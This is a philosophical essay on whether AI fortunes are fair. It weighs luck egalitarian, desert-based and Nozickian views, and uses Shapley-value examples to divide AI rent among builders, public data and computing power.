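The fortunes made from AI chips go to the shareholders and staff of the chip companies. Nvidia designed its graphics chips for video games, and researchers later found that they were very good at training neural networks. It isn't obvious whether a gain counts as chosen when a plan succeeds for reasons that weren't part of it.

Berkey's *Pandemic Windfalls and Obligations of Justice* defines a windfall as a significant economic gain that does not result from careful or strategic planning, and counts only the part that takes someone above their just share. If justice entitles a person with no wealth to $100,000 and they win $500,000 in a lottery, the windfall is $400,000. Berkey is inclined to count entirely unplanned gains even when the person was carefully planning something else. On this view, the first rise in Nvidia's value due to AI was largely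 a windfall. The company then designed chips and software specifically for AI, and the gains from those products came from a deliberate bet.

The world's billionaires gained nearly $4 trillion between March and December 2020, while millions of people fell into poverty. Writing about the COVID-19 pandemic, Berkey argues that people who receive such windfalls have a personal duty to pass them on to those who are unjustly badly off, and should not just wait for governments to tax them. People who grow rich by careful planning in an unjust society can say that they were protecting themselves against poverty, but people who receive windfalls can't. The analogy fits a landowner whose field turns out to be a good site for a data centre. It fits AI founders less well, because many of them worked for years to bring about AI, whereas nobody worked to bring about the pandemic.

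Index funds hold shares in every large listed company, so people who invest in them gain from AI without having to predict which companies will do well. These investors have no influence over how the companies perform, but they could have kept their savings in cash. Their gain is option luck compared with a saver who did keep cash, but brute luck compared with someone whose wages left nothing to save. Whether a gain counts as brute luck therefore depends partly on whom we compare the investor with.

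### Heirs and people who lose their jobs

An inherited AI fortune is brute luck for the heir, just as the aunt's house was for her niece. This is true even if the heir had long expected the money and the parents took great risks to make it.

Luck egalitarians still disagree about how much inherited wealth to tax. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Williams and Otsuka discuss Dworkin's proposal to ask how much insurance people would buy against inheriting less than others. The answer would justify a steeply progressive tax on gifts and bequests, but heirs would keep some of the money. Otsuka objects that if an equal chance to insure makes unequal inheritances fair, it should also make it fair to hand out clamshells at random to the immigrants on Dworkin's imaginary island, who use them to bid at auction. Yet Dworkin would not let them start with unequal numbers. Williams defends Dworkin,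 arguing that equality means facing the same risks on the same terms, not ending up with the same amount.

People who lose their jobs to AI also chose their occupations. But a translator who trained in 2005 had no good reason to expect that software would do most of the work within twenty years. One who trained in 2024 did, so the loss looks more like option luck. Even then, it depends on the student's alternatives. If AI threatened copywriting and paralegal work almost as much, choosing translation over them made little difference to the risk.

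As with blindness, insurance could turn some of the loss into option luck. But ordinary unemployment insurance covers time between jobs, and a translator in 2005 could hardly have bought a policy against the whole occupation disappearing. Most of the loss therefore remains brute luck.

Rodgers (2022), in *Rethinking Compensation for Bad Luck*, doubts that this calls for a payment from the lucky to the unlucky. He thinks it matters more that people have the opportunity to make up their own losses. In his example, three islanders must gather a plant to survive. One twists an ankle and arrives a day late, but the others have left enough for him, so Rodgers thinks they needn't bring him any. A displaced translator would be in this position if good jobs were still open and retraining were affordable. Rodgers also wants political systems to prevent some people from capturing resources in ways that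 keep others from recovering. If AI takes the best remaining jobs too, or a few owners control the tools that people need to start again, his argument against compensating the translator is much weaker.

### Evidence on how much luck matters

The gains from owning companies are very uneven. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), the economist Hendrik Bessembinder examined about 25,000 companies that listed shares in the United States between 1926 and 2016. More than half earned their shareholders less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt would have. The best-performing 4% accounted for the stock market's entire net gain over government debt.

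The best companies may have been better run, but luck alone can produce a similar pattern. Suppose a thousand identical companies each have an even chance every year of rising in value by 50% or falling by 40%. After ten years, the companies have gained 63% on average, but the typical one, with five good years and five bad, has lost 41%. About one in a thousand has ten good years and becomes 58 times as valuable. Its founder could probably explain the success easily, even though the company was no better than the rest. A founder's wealth is therefore weak evidence of how good the founder's decisions were.

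Luck also affects who gets the chance to invent. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patents to the tax records of 1.2 million American inventors. Children whose parents were in the richest 1% were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Maths scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap. Children who grew up around inventors in a particular field were more likely to patent in it, and girls were more likely to do so if those inventors included women. Inherited talent doesn't easily explain why inventors' children choose one narrow technology over another, though it might explain why they become inventors. The researchers used the term "lost Einsteins" for people who might have invented something if they had had a different childhood. They estimated that there would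 be four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families.

This evidence matters especially for Vallentyne's view. His critics point out that he might have to accept a caste system if a fair lottery assigned babies to castes, since everyone would have the same prospects at the start. To defend AI fortunes in the same way, an egalitarian would have to show that everyone started with equal prospects of making one, and the evidence on inventors' childhoods suggests that they did not.

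Discoveries involve luck even for people who get the chance to make them. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) mention penicillin, which grew in a stray dish, and X-rays, which someone noticed because a screen glowed. They add that even in organized research nobody can know in advance which lines of work will succeed. Many AI researchers spent years on methods that led nowhere, and some were probably as able and hard-working as those whose methods worked. Whether the successful ones still deserve their gains is a separate question.

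*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents a theoretical model of how AI wealth would be distributed. It assumes that AI replaces all human labour and that households receive the income from AI labour according to their wealth on the day this happens. A household with twice the wealth of another gets twice the AI income in the baseline case, and four times as much if the advantage of wealth is stronger. Households that expect this save more beforehand, which raises interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Because they all save more, none gets ahead of the others. If the real economy worked like this, wealth on that day would be partly a choice for people who saw AI coming and had money to save, but brute luck for people who had nothing to save or were too young to have earned anything.

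### Is effort a matter of luck too?

So far, effort has counted as choice and talent as luck, but the two may be impossible to separate. *Justice and Bad Luck* illustrates the problem with four people. Adam has little talent and makes little effort, Beatrice has a lot of talent and works hard, Claude has little talent but works hard, and Dorothy has a lot of talent but makes little effort. Adam earns 10, Beatrice earns 30, and Claude and Dorothy earn 20 each. If we reward only effort and keep the total the same, Beatrice and Claude might get 22.5 each and Adam and Dorothy 17.5 each.

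Suppose that Adam would have worked hard with talent, and that Beatrice would have been idle without it. Adam can complain that his idleness is itself bad luck. We could instead reward people for the average effort they would make across levels of talent, but then Claude gets more than Beatrice, who can complain that she worked just as hard. The lost Einsteins are in Adam's position. A girl who never met an engineer made no effort to become one, but it would be unfair to hold that against her.

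John Roemer, an economist and philosopher, proposed grouping people by their unchosen circumstances and comparing each person's effort with others' in the same group. This would give credit to someone from a poor family who worked harder than most people from similar backgrounds, even if many children of professors worked longer hours. The method doesn't settle whether anyone is ultimately responsible for their effort. If anything with lucky causes is itself luck, nobody is responsible for anything, because the causes of every decision go back to before the person was born. Many philosophers reject this principle and hold people responsible when they act on reasons in the normal way.

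### Does removing luck produce equality?

Susan Hurley argued that the aim of neutralizing luck can neither justify equality nor determine what equality requires. Two people might be stranded on separate islands, one fertile and one barren, through no choice of their own. If a powerful outsider then fertilizes the barren island and makes them equally well off, their equality is as much a matter of luck for them as their inequality was, because they controlled neither outcome. Similarly, a citizen who receives a yearly dividend from AI profits is lucky to live under a government that pays one.

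Luck egalitarians can reply that they want to remove the differences luck makes between people, not luck itself, much as a programme that helps women into university can offset discrimination without ending it. Cohen accepted that the aim of extinguishing luck's influence is not an argument for egalitarianism, because it is part of what the view means. The case for starting from equality needs another basis, such as the idea that nobody has a better claim than anyone else before we know what they did.

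This reply answers Hurley's objection, but it means that showing an AI fortune came from brute luck doesn't by itself show that equal shares are right. Someone who thinks the money should go first to the worst off can accept the result of every test above and still reject an equal dividend.

### When nobody knew the odds

The hundred investors knew that their chance was 2%, but real AI investors didn't know their odds. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Many people who founded or joined AI companies faced uncertainty.

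On Williams's reading of Dworkin, if some people produce more than others because of good fortune whose likelihood nobody could have estimated, the inequality is due to brute luck and calls for redress. A large part of the earliest AI fortunes might then be brute luck, even if the founders were brave. They could reply that they knew the odds were unknown and chose to go ahead anyway. Someone who turned down the same opportunity because it was too uncertain also made a choice.

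Both arguments are right about part of the gain. People who start a company in a new field know it may fail or make them rich, and they accept outcomes within that range. Rewards far beyond anything a reasonable person would have considered at the time are more like Smith's unexpected 40. The prices people paid can help show what they expected. An investor who pays 1 for a share that will pay either 100 or nothing, and who wants to make money, must think the chance of success is at least 1%, and so can't easily say later that success was unimaginable. A researcher who received shares before anyone had put a price on them left no such evidence.

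The reasoning that makes the founders' unexpected gains brute luck also applies to losses. In 2005, nobody could have told a student translator how likely AI was to take over the work, so losing that work counts as brute luck too.

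## Working out what AI builders deserve

A founder may deserve a fortune that came partly from brute luck. *Why not be a desertist?* (Brouwer and Mulligan 2018) uses the example of Bill Gates, who achieved his goal of putting a computer in every home through intelligence, hard work and the good fortune of having rich parents. Gates didn't choose his parents or his intelligence, so a strict luck egalitarian would redistribute the wealth that came from them. Brouwer and Mulligan think this is at least too quick, because Gates made a real contribution to society and people deserve rewards for their contributions. Philosophers who hold that justice means giving people what they deserve call themselves desertists.

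Desertists are sometimes more generous than luck egalitarians to people who suffer losses. In another of Brouwer and Mulligan's cases, Tracy is burned while rescuing a neighbour from a house fire. She chose to go in, so her injuries are option luck, and a strict luck egalitarian would not compensate her. Desertists would, because she saved a life. They could similarly argue that the AI company that lost customers by testing its product for longer deserves compensation.

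A claim of desert has three parts: a person, the thing they deserve, and the basis on which they deserve it. The basis has to be a fact about that person, so Fred can't deserve prison for David's crimes. The thing deserved also has to fit the basis. A runner's speed, for example, may earn him a gold medal but not several billion dollars.

### Contribution

Duncan observes in *Of Fortunes and Fortune* that many Americans believe a free market gives people what they deserve, because hard workers earn more than lazy ones and good ideas earn more than bad ones. The economist Gregory Mankiw defends a version of this view in *Defending the One Percent* (2013). He imagines a society with equal incomes in which someone like Steve Jobs or J. K. Rowling offers a new product. Everyone who buys it thinks it is worth the price, and the seller becomes rich. Mankiw sees nothing unfair in this, because he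 thinks people's incomes should match what they contribute.

David Miller, a political philosopher, measures a contribution by adding up the most that each consumer would pay for it. In the invented example, users value the service at 100 and pay 40, so by this measure its providers could say they receive too little. But the company added only 21 to the surplus compared with a slightly worse rival, and it kept 16.

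Mulligan thinks rewards should be proportional to contributions. In The Inequality Podcast's *Thomas Mulligan Transcript* (2026), he says that if Anne contributes twice as much as Beth to a community garden, she deserves twice as much of what it produces. He also describes an heir who invests $10 million and receives $500,000 a year. The money contributes to the economy, but the heir doesn't, so an AI founder's heir would not deserve the income from inherited shares.

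It is harder to work out what share each person deserves in an economy than in a garden. A review of Mulligan's *Justice and the Meritocratic State* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people agree that everyone should get their due but disagree about how much money a chief executive or a music star is due. They also disagree about what makes someone deserving. *Desert and Equality* (Franzen, 2025) bases desert on how morally praiseworthy people's behaviour has been, while Brouwer and Mulligan would reward a useful contribution even from a vicious person.

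### Risk

Investors often say they deserve their gains because they could have lost their money. The policy writer Bruenig, in *Desert and Capitalism Again*, tests this with three people who start with the same amount of money. A and B buy equally risky assets, and C keeps the money in cash. A gains $1,000, B loses $100, and C neither gains nor loses. If taking risks made people deserving, A and B would deserve the same amount, and both would deserve more than C. But B ends up with less than C. Bruenig concludes that a defence of investors' gains has to rest on something other than desert, such as efficiency or rights.

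An investor could reply that risk-takers deserve good odds rather than good results, and that A and B had the same odds. But this justifies investors keeping only the normal return, which includes compensation for the risk of failure, and not the rent of 16.

Kershnar (2005), in *Giving Capitalists Their Due*, argues instead that capitalists generally deserve their profits and losses because of what they contribute to the general welfare, though market imperfections make the match inexact. On this view, perhaps B deserved to lose money for funding something that nobody wanted. Bruenig answers that owning capital isn't productive, even if the capital itself may be. Someone in a coma can receive dividends, and the owner of a blind trust doesn't know what it holds. A venture investor who spots an unknown AI company and advises its founders does contribute something, but what the fund's clients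 contribute besides money is much harder to say.

### Discovery and lucky discoveries

The economist Israel Kirzner offers builders another defence in *Discovery, Capitalism, and Distributive Justice* (1989). He argues that an opportunity nobody has noticed doesn't exist for practical purposes, so the person who notices it in effect creates it and may keep the gain, on the principle of "finders, keepers". Most debates about fairness, by contrast, assume there is already something to divide. Kirzner denies that such discoveries are mere luck, because noticing what others have missed takes alertness. For example, text had been on the internet for years before anyone saw how valuable it was for training chatbots.

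A discoverer's contribution depends on how soon someone else would have made the same discovery. If a rival would have made it a year later, the discoverer brought the gain forward by a year. That is worth one year's rent of 16, not the 160 that buyers paid the founders for all the future rent. "Finders, keepers" also gives everything to the winner and nothing to a competitor who was a week behind. That is a poor measure of what each deserves, though it may be a convenient way to settle who owns something.

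Some discoveries do depend on luck. In 1928 Alexander Fleming came back from holiday to find that a mould was stopping bacteria from growing in one of his dishes. He didn't apply for a patent on penicillin, because he thought nature had invented it. The legal scholar Mark Lemley objected that intellectual property law gives valuable patents to accidental discoverers, and valuable copyrights to photographers who happened to be in the right place. In *Lucky IP*, Goold and Simon (2022) argue that lucky creators like Fleming are usually entitled to own what they create. They start from John Locke's argument that people own themselves, and so come to own unowned things they mix their labour with.

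Goold and Simon reply that most of these creations combine luck with labour. Fleming, for example, was running experiments and understood what the mould was doing. They call such creations "normally" lucky and think their creators have usually worked enough to own them. This argument doesn't cover "purely" lucky creations, which no one's labour can explain, but the law rarely grants ownership of those. By this standard, a team has worked enough to own a model it spent months training, even if the model turns out to do something nobody planned.

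But this doesn't show that the owner deserves more than an unlucky competitor. Louis Pasteur and others had experimented with moulds since the late nineteenth century, and Goold and Simon say that only luck seems to separate them from Fleming. A right to own something also doesn't determine how much money it should bring in.

Mulligan (2018), in *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?*, denies that people deserve rewards for purely lucky contributions. In his example, one chief executive takes expert advice and buys a sensible amount of oil, while another foolishly spends all the firm's cash on it. When an earthquake destroys oil facilities and the price soars, the careful executive's firm closes and the foolish one's prospers. The foolish executive kept a firm going, but Mulligan thinks the careful one deserves his salary more. Real firms often ignore this difference. Mulligan cites Marianne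 Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that a 1% rise in a firm's accounting return raised the chief executive's pay by about 2%, whether the rise in return came from good management or luck.

If Mulligan is right, a founder who chose a successful research method on a whim deserves less than one who had good reasons for choosing a method that failed. This is difficult to apply in practice, because once a method has worked, almost any reason for choosing it looks good.

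### Does luck in talent cancel desert?

Rawls argued that people don't deserve their natural talents any more than their starting places in society. If we deserve a reward only when we also deserve whatever made it possible, talented builders don't deserve to be richer than anyone else. A blog post on Econlib calls this view bizarre, because it implies that great athletes don't deserve to win and smart students don't deserve better grades. *How to Deserve* (Schmidtz, 2008) observes that most people think we can deserve things for excellent performance even when it depends partly on natural gifts.

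Desertists disagree about which kinds of luck reduce what a person deserves. Brouwer and Mulligan describe a conventional position, held by Miller among others, on which only luck in the performance itself counts, such as the unexpected death of a major competitor. On this view, Gates's intelligence and rich parents don't reduce what he deserves. Stricter desertists also discount the advantages of a rich family and some natural gifts, though they would still let Gates keep more than luck egalitarians would.

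Mulligan wants to remove the advantages of family background by giving everyone equal opportunities, which he considers essential to a merit-based society. In his view, rewarding merit without asking how people came by it isn't a persuasive theory of justice. This weakens the case for today's AI fortunes, because children from rich families are much more likely to become inventors.

Mulligan's more unusual argument is that our inborn talents aren't a matter of luck. The philosopher Saul Kripke held that nobody could have come from a different sperm and egg. Mulligan infers that we couldn't have had different genes, and luck requires that things could have gone otherwise. Napoletano (2023), in *Can Essentiality of Origin Save Meritocracy From The Luck Objection?*, accepts this for the sake of argument but argues that luck still affects what talents are worth. Talents are worth more when they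 are in demand. Strong chess players, for example, could earn more after the television series *The Queen's Gambit* made chess popular. Their value also depends on other people's talents, so the second-best musician would deserve more if the best had never existed. And it depends on what society has built, since chess players could not reach huge audiences without streaming platforms.

All of this applies to AI researchers. Someone with the same gift for mathematics in 1950 could not have used it to train a language model, because the chips and digital text didn't exist. Researchers are also paid more today because few other people can do the work.

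Napoletano's deeper objection is that people deserve rewards only to the extent that they are responsible for what they are rewarded for. Even if I couldn't have had different genes, I'm not responsible for the ones I have. This seems to me the better argument, but it only reduces what talented people deserve, because researchers are still at least partly responsible for developing their gifts and for what they do with them.

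### Do people deserve economic rents?

Mulligan's 2018 paper is especially relevant to AI because it is about economic rent. He argues that people don't deserve their rents, so justice doesn't forbid taking them away. His examples include extra pay that doesn't reflect a contribution to the economy, such as what good-looking workers earn for their looks. In one study, plain workers earned 9% less and beautiful ones 5% more than otherwise similar people. Another example is the extra pay that executives get by influencing the directors who set their salaries.

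Superstars are a harder case, because they do contribute a lot. Mulligan says many singers are only slightly less talented than Katy Perry but earn almost nothing, while she earns $33 million a year. He thinks Perry deserves to earn more than they do in proportion to the difference in ability, but doesn't deserve the part of her income that comes from a lack of competition. AI companies may be in a similar position, because customers anywhere can use the best model, so a small lead can bring in a lot of extra revenue. If a model is 10% better than its rival and earns ten times as much, most of the difference is undeserved by Mulligan's standard.

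The amount of rent depends on people's alternatives, however. Suppose a researcher would do her job for $300,000, but a rival company offers her $9 million and her employer pays her $9.1 million to stay. Under Mulligan's definition, only $100,000 of that is rent, because she gives up $9 million by staying. If no company could bid for her, she would do the same work for $300,000. Her rent therefore seems small if we look at her employer alone, but large if we look at the whole industry.

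### Dividing a joint product

Even if builders can deserve some of the rent, we need to know how much of it they produced. Suppose three contributors produce the rent of 16: the builders (B), public knowledge and data (K), and large-scale computing power (C). B and K can produce a rent of 4 without C, using ordinary computers. All three together produce 16, and every other combination produces nothing.

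We could ask how much would be lost without each contributor. Without B the whole 16 would be lost, the same is true of K, and without C the loss would be 12. These losses add up to 44, but there is only 16 to divide, so we can't give every contributor the full amount that would be lost without it.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. The **Shapley value** is a contributor's average added value over every order in which the contributors could join. With three contributors there are six orders:

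| Order of joining | Added by B | Added by K | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, K, C | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| B, C, K | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| K, B, C | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| K, C, B | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, K | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| C, K, B | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 4 |

In the first row, B joins first and adds nothing. K then joins and raises the rent to 4, and C raises it to 16. Averaging each column gives B 6, K 6 and C 4. These shares come on top of what the company has already paid for salaries, chips, power and the normal return.

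The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only rule that meets four simple conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Contributors who always add the same amount must receive the same share, and those who add nothing must receive nothing. If there are two products, each contributor's shares of the two must add up to its share of both together. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) describes how economists use the Shapley value to estimate how much factors such as education and gender contribute to income inequality. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes using it to pay copyright owners whose work helps generate new material.

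### When someone else could do the same work

Suppose two companies could do the building equally well, and only one is needed. A builder then adds something only if it joins before the other. Four contributors can join in 24 orders, and averaging over them gives each builder 1.67, K 7.67 and C 5. The product and the work needed to build it are the same as before, but the builders' combined share has fallen from 6 to 3.33. With ten interchangeable builders, their combined share would be about 0.55.

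If the rival's product would yield only three quarters as much rent, the better builder gets 2.75, the rival gets 1.25, K gets 7.25 and C gets 4.75. Having the better product therefore raises a builder's share, but by much less than being irreplaceable would.

Real AI companies seem fairly replaceable. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that competition between them will stay fierce because they will struggle to lock in customers. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) says that frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. But if the companies are interchangeable, competition may leave little rent to divide. A large and lasting rent would suggest that something is hard to replace, though it might be the chips or the money to buy them rather than the builders' skill.

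It is also doubtful that the Shapley value measures what people deserve. The rival in the example receives a share even if it never builds anything, because it could have. If the rival went out of business, the remaining builder's share would rise from 1.67 to 6 even if it did no extra work. According to Napoletano, Mulligan thinks people don't deserve extra income that they receive only because their skills are scarce. Yet under the Shapley value, scarcity increases a contributor's share.

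### Mulligan on what AI companies deserve

Mulligan nevertheless uses the Shapley value for AI. In *What Do AI Companies Deserve?*, which he summarises in *AI distribution and Shapley value* (Mulligan 2026), he separates what developers contribute to their models from what other people or the public contribute. Developers' contributions include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses, while others contribute the public training data and some of the algorithms. He argues that neither the companies that develop leading models nor the traditional firms that use AI in production deserve all their income, and that the amount they do deserve is plausibly small. He then proposes taxing AI systems according to their ability.

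The argument assumes that people and companies deserve income for their contributions, and that the public's knowledge and data count as a contribution by someone other than the company. If we accept both assumptions, we can easily show that the companies don't deserve the whole surplus. In the example, the builders get 6 of the 16.

It is harder to show that the deserved amount is small. Six is more than a third of the rent, and the company receives its costs and normal return in addition. The share drops to about a tenth of the rent if there are two interchangeable builders. But the deserved amount can also be larger than 6, depending on whom we count.

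### Who counts as a contributor?

The Shapley value tells us how to divide a total among a list of contributors, but we have to write the list ourselves. The example gives very different results with different lists:

| Who counts | Builders | Knowledge and data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the builders | 16 | none | none |
| Builders and compute, with knowledge as a free background | 10 | none | 6 |
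| Builders and knowledge, with compute already paid for | 8 | 8 | none |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Algorithms and data as two separate contributors | 4.33 | 8.67 | 3 |
| Founders and engineers as two separate contributors | 8.67 | 4.33 | 3 |

The last two rows assume that both halves of the divided group are indispensable. Splitting a group in this way increases its combined share, and merging groups can reduce it. If the company buys the data centres, so that B and C count as one contributor, their combined share falls from 10 to 8, though nobody has become more or less productive. Data dividend researchers have faced the same problem, and Data Leverage mentions work by Bax that uses the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that divides the total among fixed groups before dividing each group's share among its members. With this method, the builders get 6 again if algorithms and data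 form one group, but someone still has to decide on the groups.

Copying can also distort the shares. If someone duplicates the public data and the copy counts as a separate contributor, K's share falls from 6 to 1.67, and the copier also gets 1.67. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) avoids this by restricting the order in which contributors can join, so that copies come after the originals and earn nothing. But ordering contributors by when they first existed would create another problem. Public knowledge existed before the AI companies, so K would always join first in the example and get nothing, because knowledge alone produces no rent. The builders would then get 10 and compute would get 6.

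So Mulligan's general conclusion holds for most of these lists, as long as public knowledge counts and doesn't always come first. The claim that the deserved income is small depends much more on the details.

### Does using free knowledge create a debt?

Builders can object to counting public knowledge at all. Anyone may read a published paper, and reading it leaves just as much for everyone else, so it isn't obvious that the reader owes anybody anything.

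But people can owe nothing for the help they had and still not deserve full credit for the result. Athletics officials don't recognize a 100-metre record if the tailwind was stronger than two metres per second. The sprinter owes nothing for the wind, but the time isn't entirely the sprinter's achievement. Similarly, a builder may owe nothing for using an old theorem and still not deserve credit for what the theorem contributed.

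The builder might answer that all its competitors had the same public knowledge. This is a good reason to ignore that knowledge when comparing AI companies, but a weaker one when comparing a company's founder with a translator who never had the training or money to turn published research into a product. Some of K also belongs to living authors, so not all of it is free for anyone to use. Whether the company owes them something depends on property rights as well as desert.

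### Who deserves the public's share?

Even if we agree that public knowledge and data contributed 6, it is unclear who deserves the money. Some of the credit belongs to mathematicians who died centuries ago. I can't deserve a payment for Isaac Newton's work, because desert has to rest on a fact about me. Mulligan's argument against the heir also applies here. If a founder's children don't deserve income from what their parent did, citizens don't deserve income from what earlier generations did.

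Living writers and artists have a better claim, but paying each of them what they deserve is difficult. If the 6 is $6 billion, dividing it among 500 million contributors gives each $12. Some contributed far more than others, and market prices don't show which ones. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* argues that the price of information reflects bargaining power rather than value, and that one person's data is worth little alone. The law also prevents contributors from organizing to demand better terms.

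So even if the builders deserve only 6, it doesn't follow that the public deserves the rest. There may be a part that nobody deserves. Taking that part from the builders wouldn't deprive them of anything they deserve, but we would need a reason other than desert to give it to anyone else.

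## Weighing property rights against claims to shared knowledge and data

People can own things they don't deserve. Few people think lottery winners deserve their prizes, but taking a prize away after a fair draw looks like theft. Defenders of property rights can say the same about the part of an AI fortune that the builders don't deserve. Nozick's entitlement theory is the best-known defence of this kind.

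### Nozick's entitlement theory

In Nozick's theory, people may acquire things that nobody owns, or receive things from their owners through a sale, gift or bequest. If someone acquires something wrongly, for instance by stealing a neighbour's goat, justice requires rectification, in this case returning the goat.

It follows that nobody can tell whether a distribution is just by looking at the amounts alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates this with three people, A, B and C, whose incomes might be 12, 10 and 9; 4, 22 and 13; or 20, 8 and 8. An egalitarian would prefer the first distribution. But it no longer looks like the just one if A earns 4 as B's slave, 12 while B and C still exploit him like a slave for one week a month, and 20 when he is completely free.

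In his most famous argument, Nozick asks readers to imagine that incomes are distributed in a way they consider fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who becomes $250,000 richer. If the fans had a right to their money and chose to give it to him, it is hard to see how the result could be unjust. If justice requires taking the money back, the fans never had the right to spend it as they liked.

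We can replace Chamberlain with the AI company from the invented example. Users choose to pay it $40 billion for a service that is worth $100 billion to them. The argument doesn't require the founders to be talented, hard-working or brave. It equally protects a founder who succeeded on a whim and an heir who has never worked.

Rawls replied that a just society announces its taxes in advance, so Chamberlain earns his money knowing that he will keep only part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Nozick's behalf that the rules can't stay fixed. A government that wants to do the best it can for the worst off has to change its taxes whenever the economy changes unexpectedly, and so has to break its earlier promises. The arrival of AI is a good example. This reply is strongest against a special tax on AI fortunes already made, and much weaker against a tax announced before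 people invest.

Nozick also argued that people who take the results of someone's labour become part-owners of that person. This is a stronger objection to taxing an engineer's wages than to taxing shares that rise in value without any work by their owner.

According to Mack's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Hillel Steiner pointed out another limit of the Chamberlain argument. It counts against repeatedly adjusting people's holdings, but not against a particular way of assigning them at the start. Nozick therefore needs a separate argument that the first holdings were just.

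### Did AI companies acquire their training data justly?

Chamberlain uses his own body to play, whereas an AI company builds its model from text, pictures and code that other people made, so its right to the model depends partly on its right to those materials. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, compares ownership to a royal pedigree. Just as Elizabeth's title to the English throne is only as good as William the Conqueror's, the title to a made thing is only as good as the titles to whatever went into it.

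Suppose one company buys and scans a million books, while another downloads pirated copies. They train equally good models and earn the same rent. A luck egalitarian might see little difference between the owners' fortunes, but a follower of Nozick who accepts copyright would see a large difference, because the second company took something without permission and owes rectification.

Text on public websites is a harder case, and Nozick gives little help with it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he never formulated his principles of acquisition and transfer. The encyclopedia discusses Cohen's example of a rolling pin that rolls from one kitchen into another, where the neighbour mistakes it for one he lost long ago. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the pin still belongs to its first owner, because a transfer seems to need informed and voluntary dealing between the two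 people. A company that honestly believes public text is free for training may be in the neighbour's position.

The company could reply that it took nothing by copying the text, since the authors still have their books. Some libertarians reject copyright for this reason. But by the same reasoning, rivals don't wrong the company by training a model on its model's answers, provided they don't breach a contract or hack its computers. In the example, if rivals did this until the price fell from 40 to 24, the company would have no rent left. A company that relies on copyright or patents to protect its rent can't consistently deny the same protection to writers.

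If the company did violate the writers' rights, it may owe them more than they lost. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Nozick thought that due compensation is what people would have accepted beforehand, which gives them a share of the gain. In the example, writers and illustrators lost 3. Suppose that without their work the company's rent would have been 6 instead of 16. As a group, they would have refused anything below 3, and the company would have refused to pay more than 10, so the price would have been between the two. A writer bargaining alone would have got much less, because the company could do without any one book and would compete with its author anyway.

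### Artists' work and everyone's data

Licensing can settle some of these claims in advance. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, describes the digital artist Greg Rutkowski, who had posted many fantasy pictures online with detailed descriptions. In 2022, users of AI image generators noticed that they often imitated his style. Furendal thinks it would be relatively easy to pay people like Rutkowski through licences, because we know who made the pictures. Adobe has already paid about $3 a minute for short videos of people walking or opening a door, to train a video generator. Once a company has paid artists for such work, their claim gives them no reason to demand part of the company.

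Licensing works much less well for other data, such as the records people leave when they use websites, phones and apps. One person's records are practically worthless until someone combines them with many other people's. Some companies help people sell their data, but most users can earn only $5 to $15 a month.

Fair contracts are also hard to write for uses that nobody has thought of yet. Programmers have answered each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008. When the company sold AI developers access to the answers, it told contributors who complained that they had accepted its terms of service. Furendal thinks they can reasonably object that they didn't know their answers could be used in this way. A defender of property could reply that sellers rarely foresee everything a buyer will do, and that the sale of a field still stands if the buyer later finds oil under it.

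Furendal concludes that we should treat data as a "digital commons", a resource that people own collectively. Everyone, including people who have never written anything online, then has a claim to compensation when private companies enclose it. He compares this to Thomas Paine's argument in the 1790s that the earth was common property, so people who could no longer use land that had become private were due compensation. Paine proposed a grant for everyone at age 21.

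This argument supports sharing the money but not public ownership of AI companies, as Furendal accepts, because the government could fund a grant or a basic income from taxes. His main reason for going further is that AI companies could become rich enough to weaken the taxes and laws that govern them. Redistribution wouldn't be enough then, and he thinks the public may need seats where the companies make their decisions.

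Furendal also suggests that a public fund holding AI shares might avoid the complaint that taxes take what belongs to other people, because citizens would receive dividends as owners. This would probably not satisfy Nozick. A law that forces a company to hand over shares takes its owners' property just as a tax does, unless the public already had a right to part of the company.

### Does copying leave enough for others?

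John Locke held that people may take unowned things for themselves as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition called the **Lockean proviso**. Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) contains a weaker version, in which taking something must not worsen the position of people who can no longer use it, unless the taker compensates them. Under this version, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if the other holes dried up through no fault of his. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may sell it only on her own terms, because everyone else can still get the chemicals.

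An AI company looks more like the researcher than the owner of the water hole, since a website is still there after the company has copied it. Furendal considers a similar objection to his own view. The objection compares data to a stream. Companies that build power stations on the stream own the electricity, but the water still flows for anyone who wants to build another station.

Nozick's proviso doesn't help translators who lose customers to AI either. If I buy materials, make what you make and win your customers, Nozick doesn't count this as worsening your position in the relevant sense.

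Nozick also sets a very low baseline for judging whether people are worse off, roughly how well they would live if nobody had ever turned natural resources into private property. Otsuka objects that this lets a "first grabber" take every opportunity, as long as everyone else lives no worse than hunters and gatherers on unowned land. By this standard, one company could control all advanced AI while most people's incomes fell by half, and still owe them nothing.

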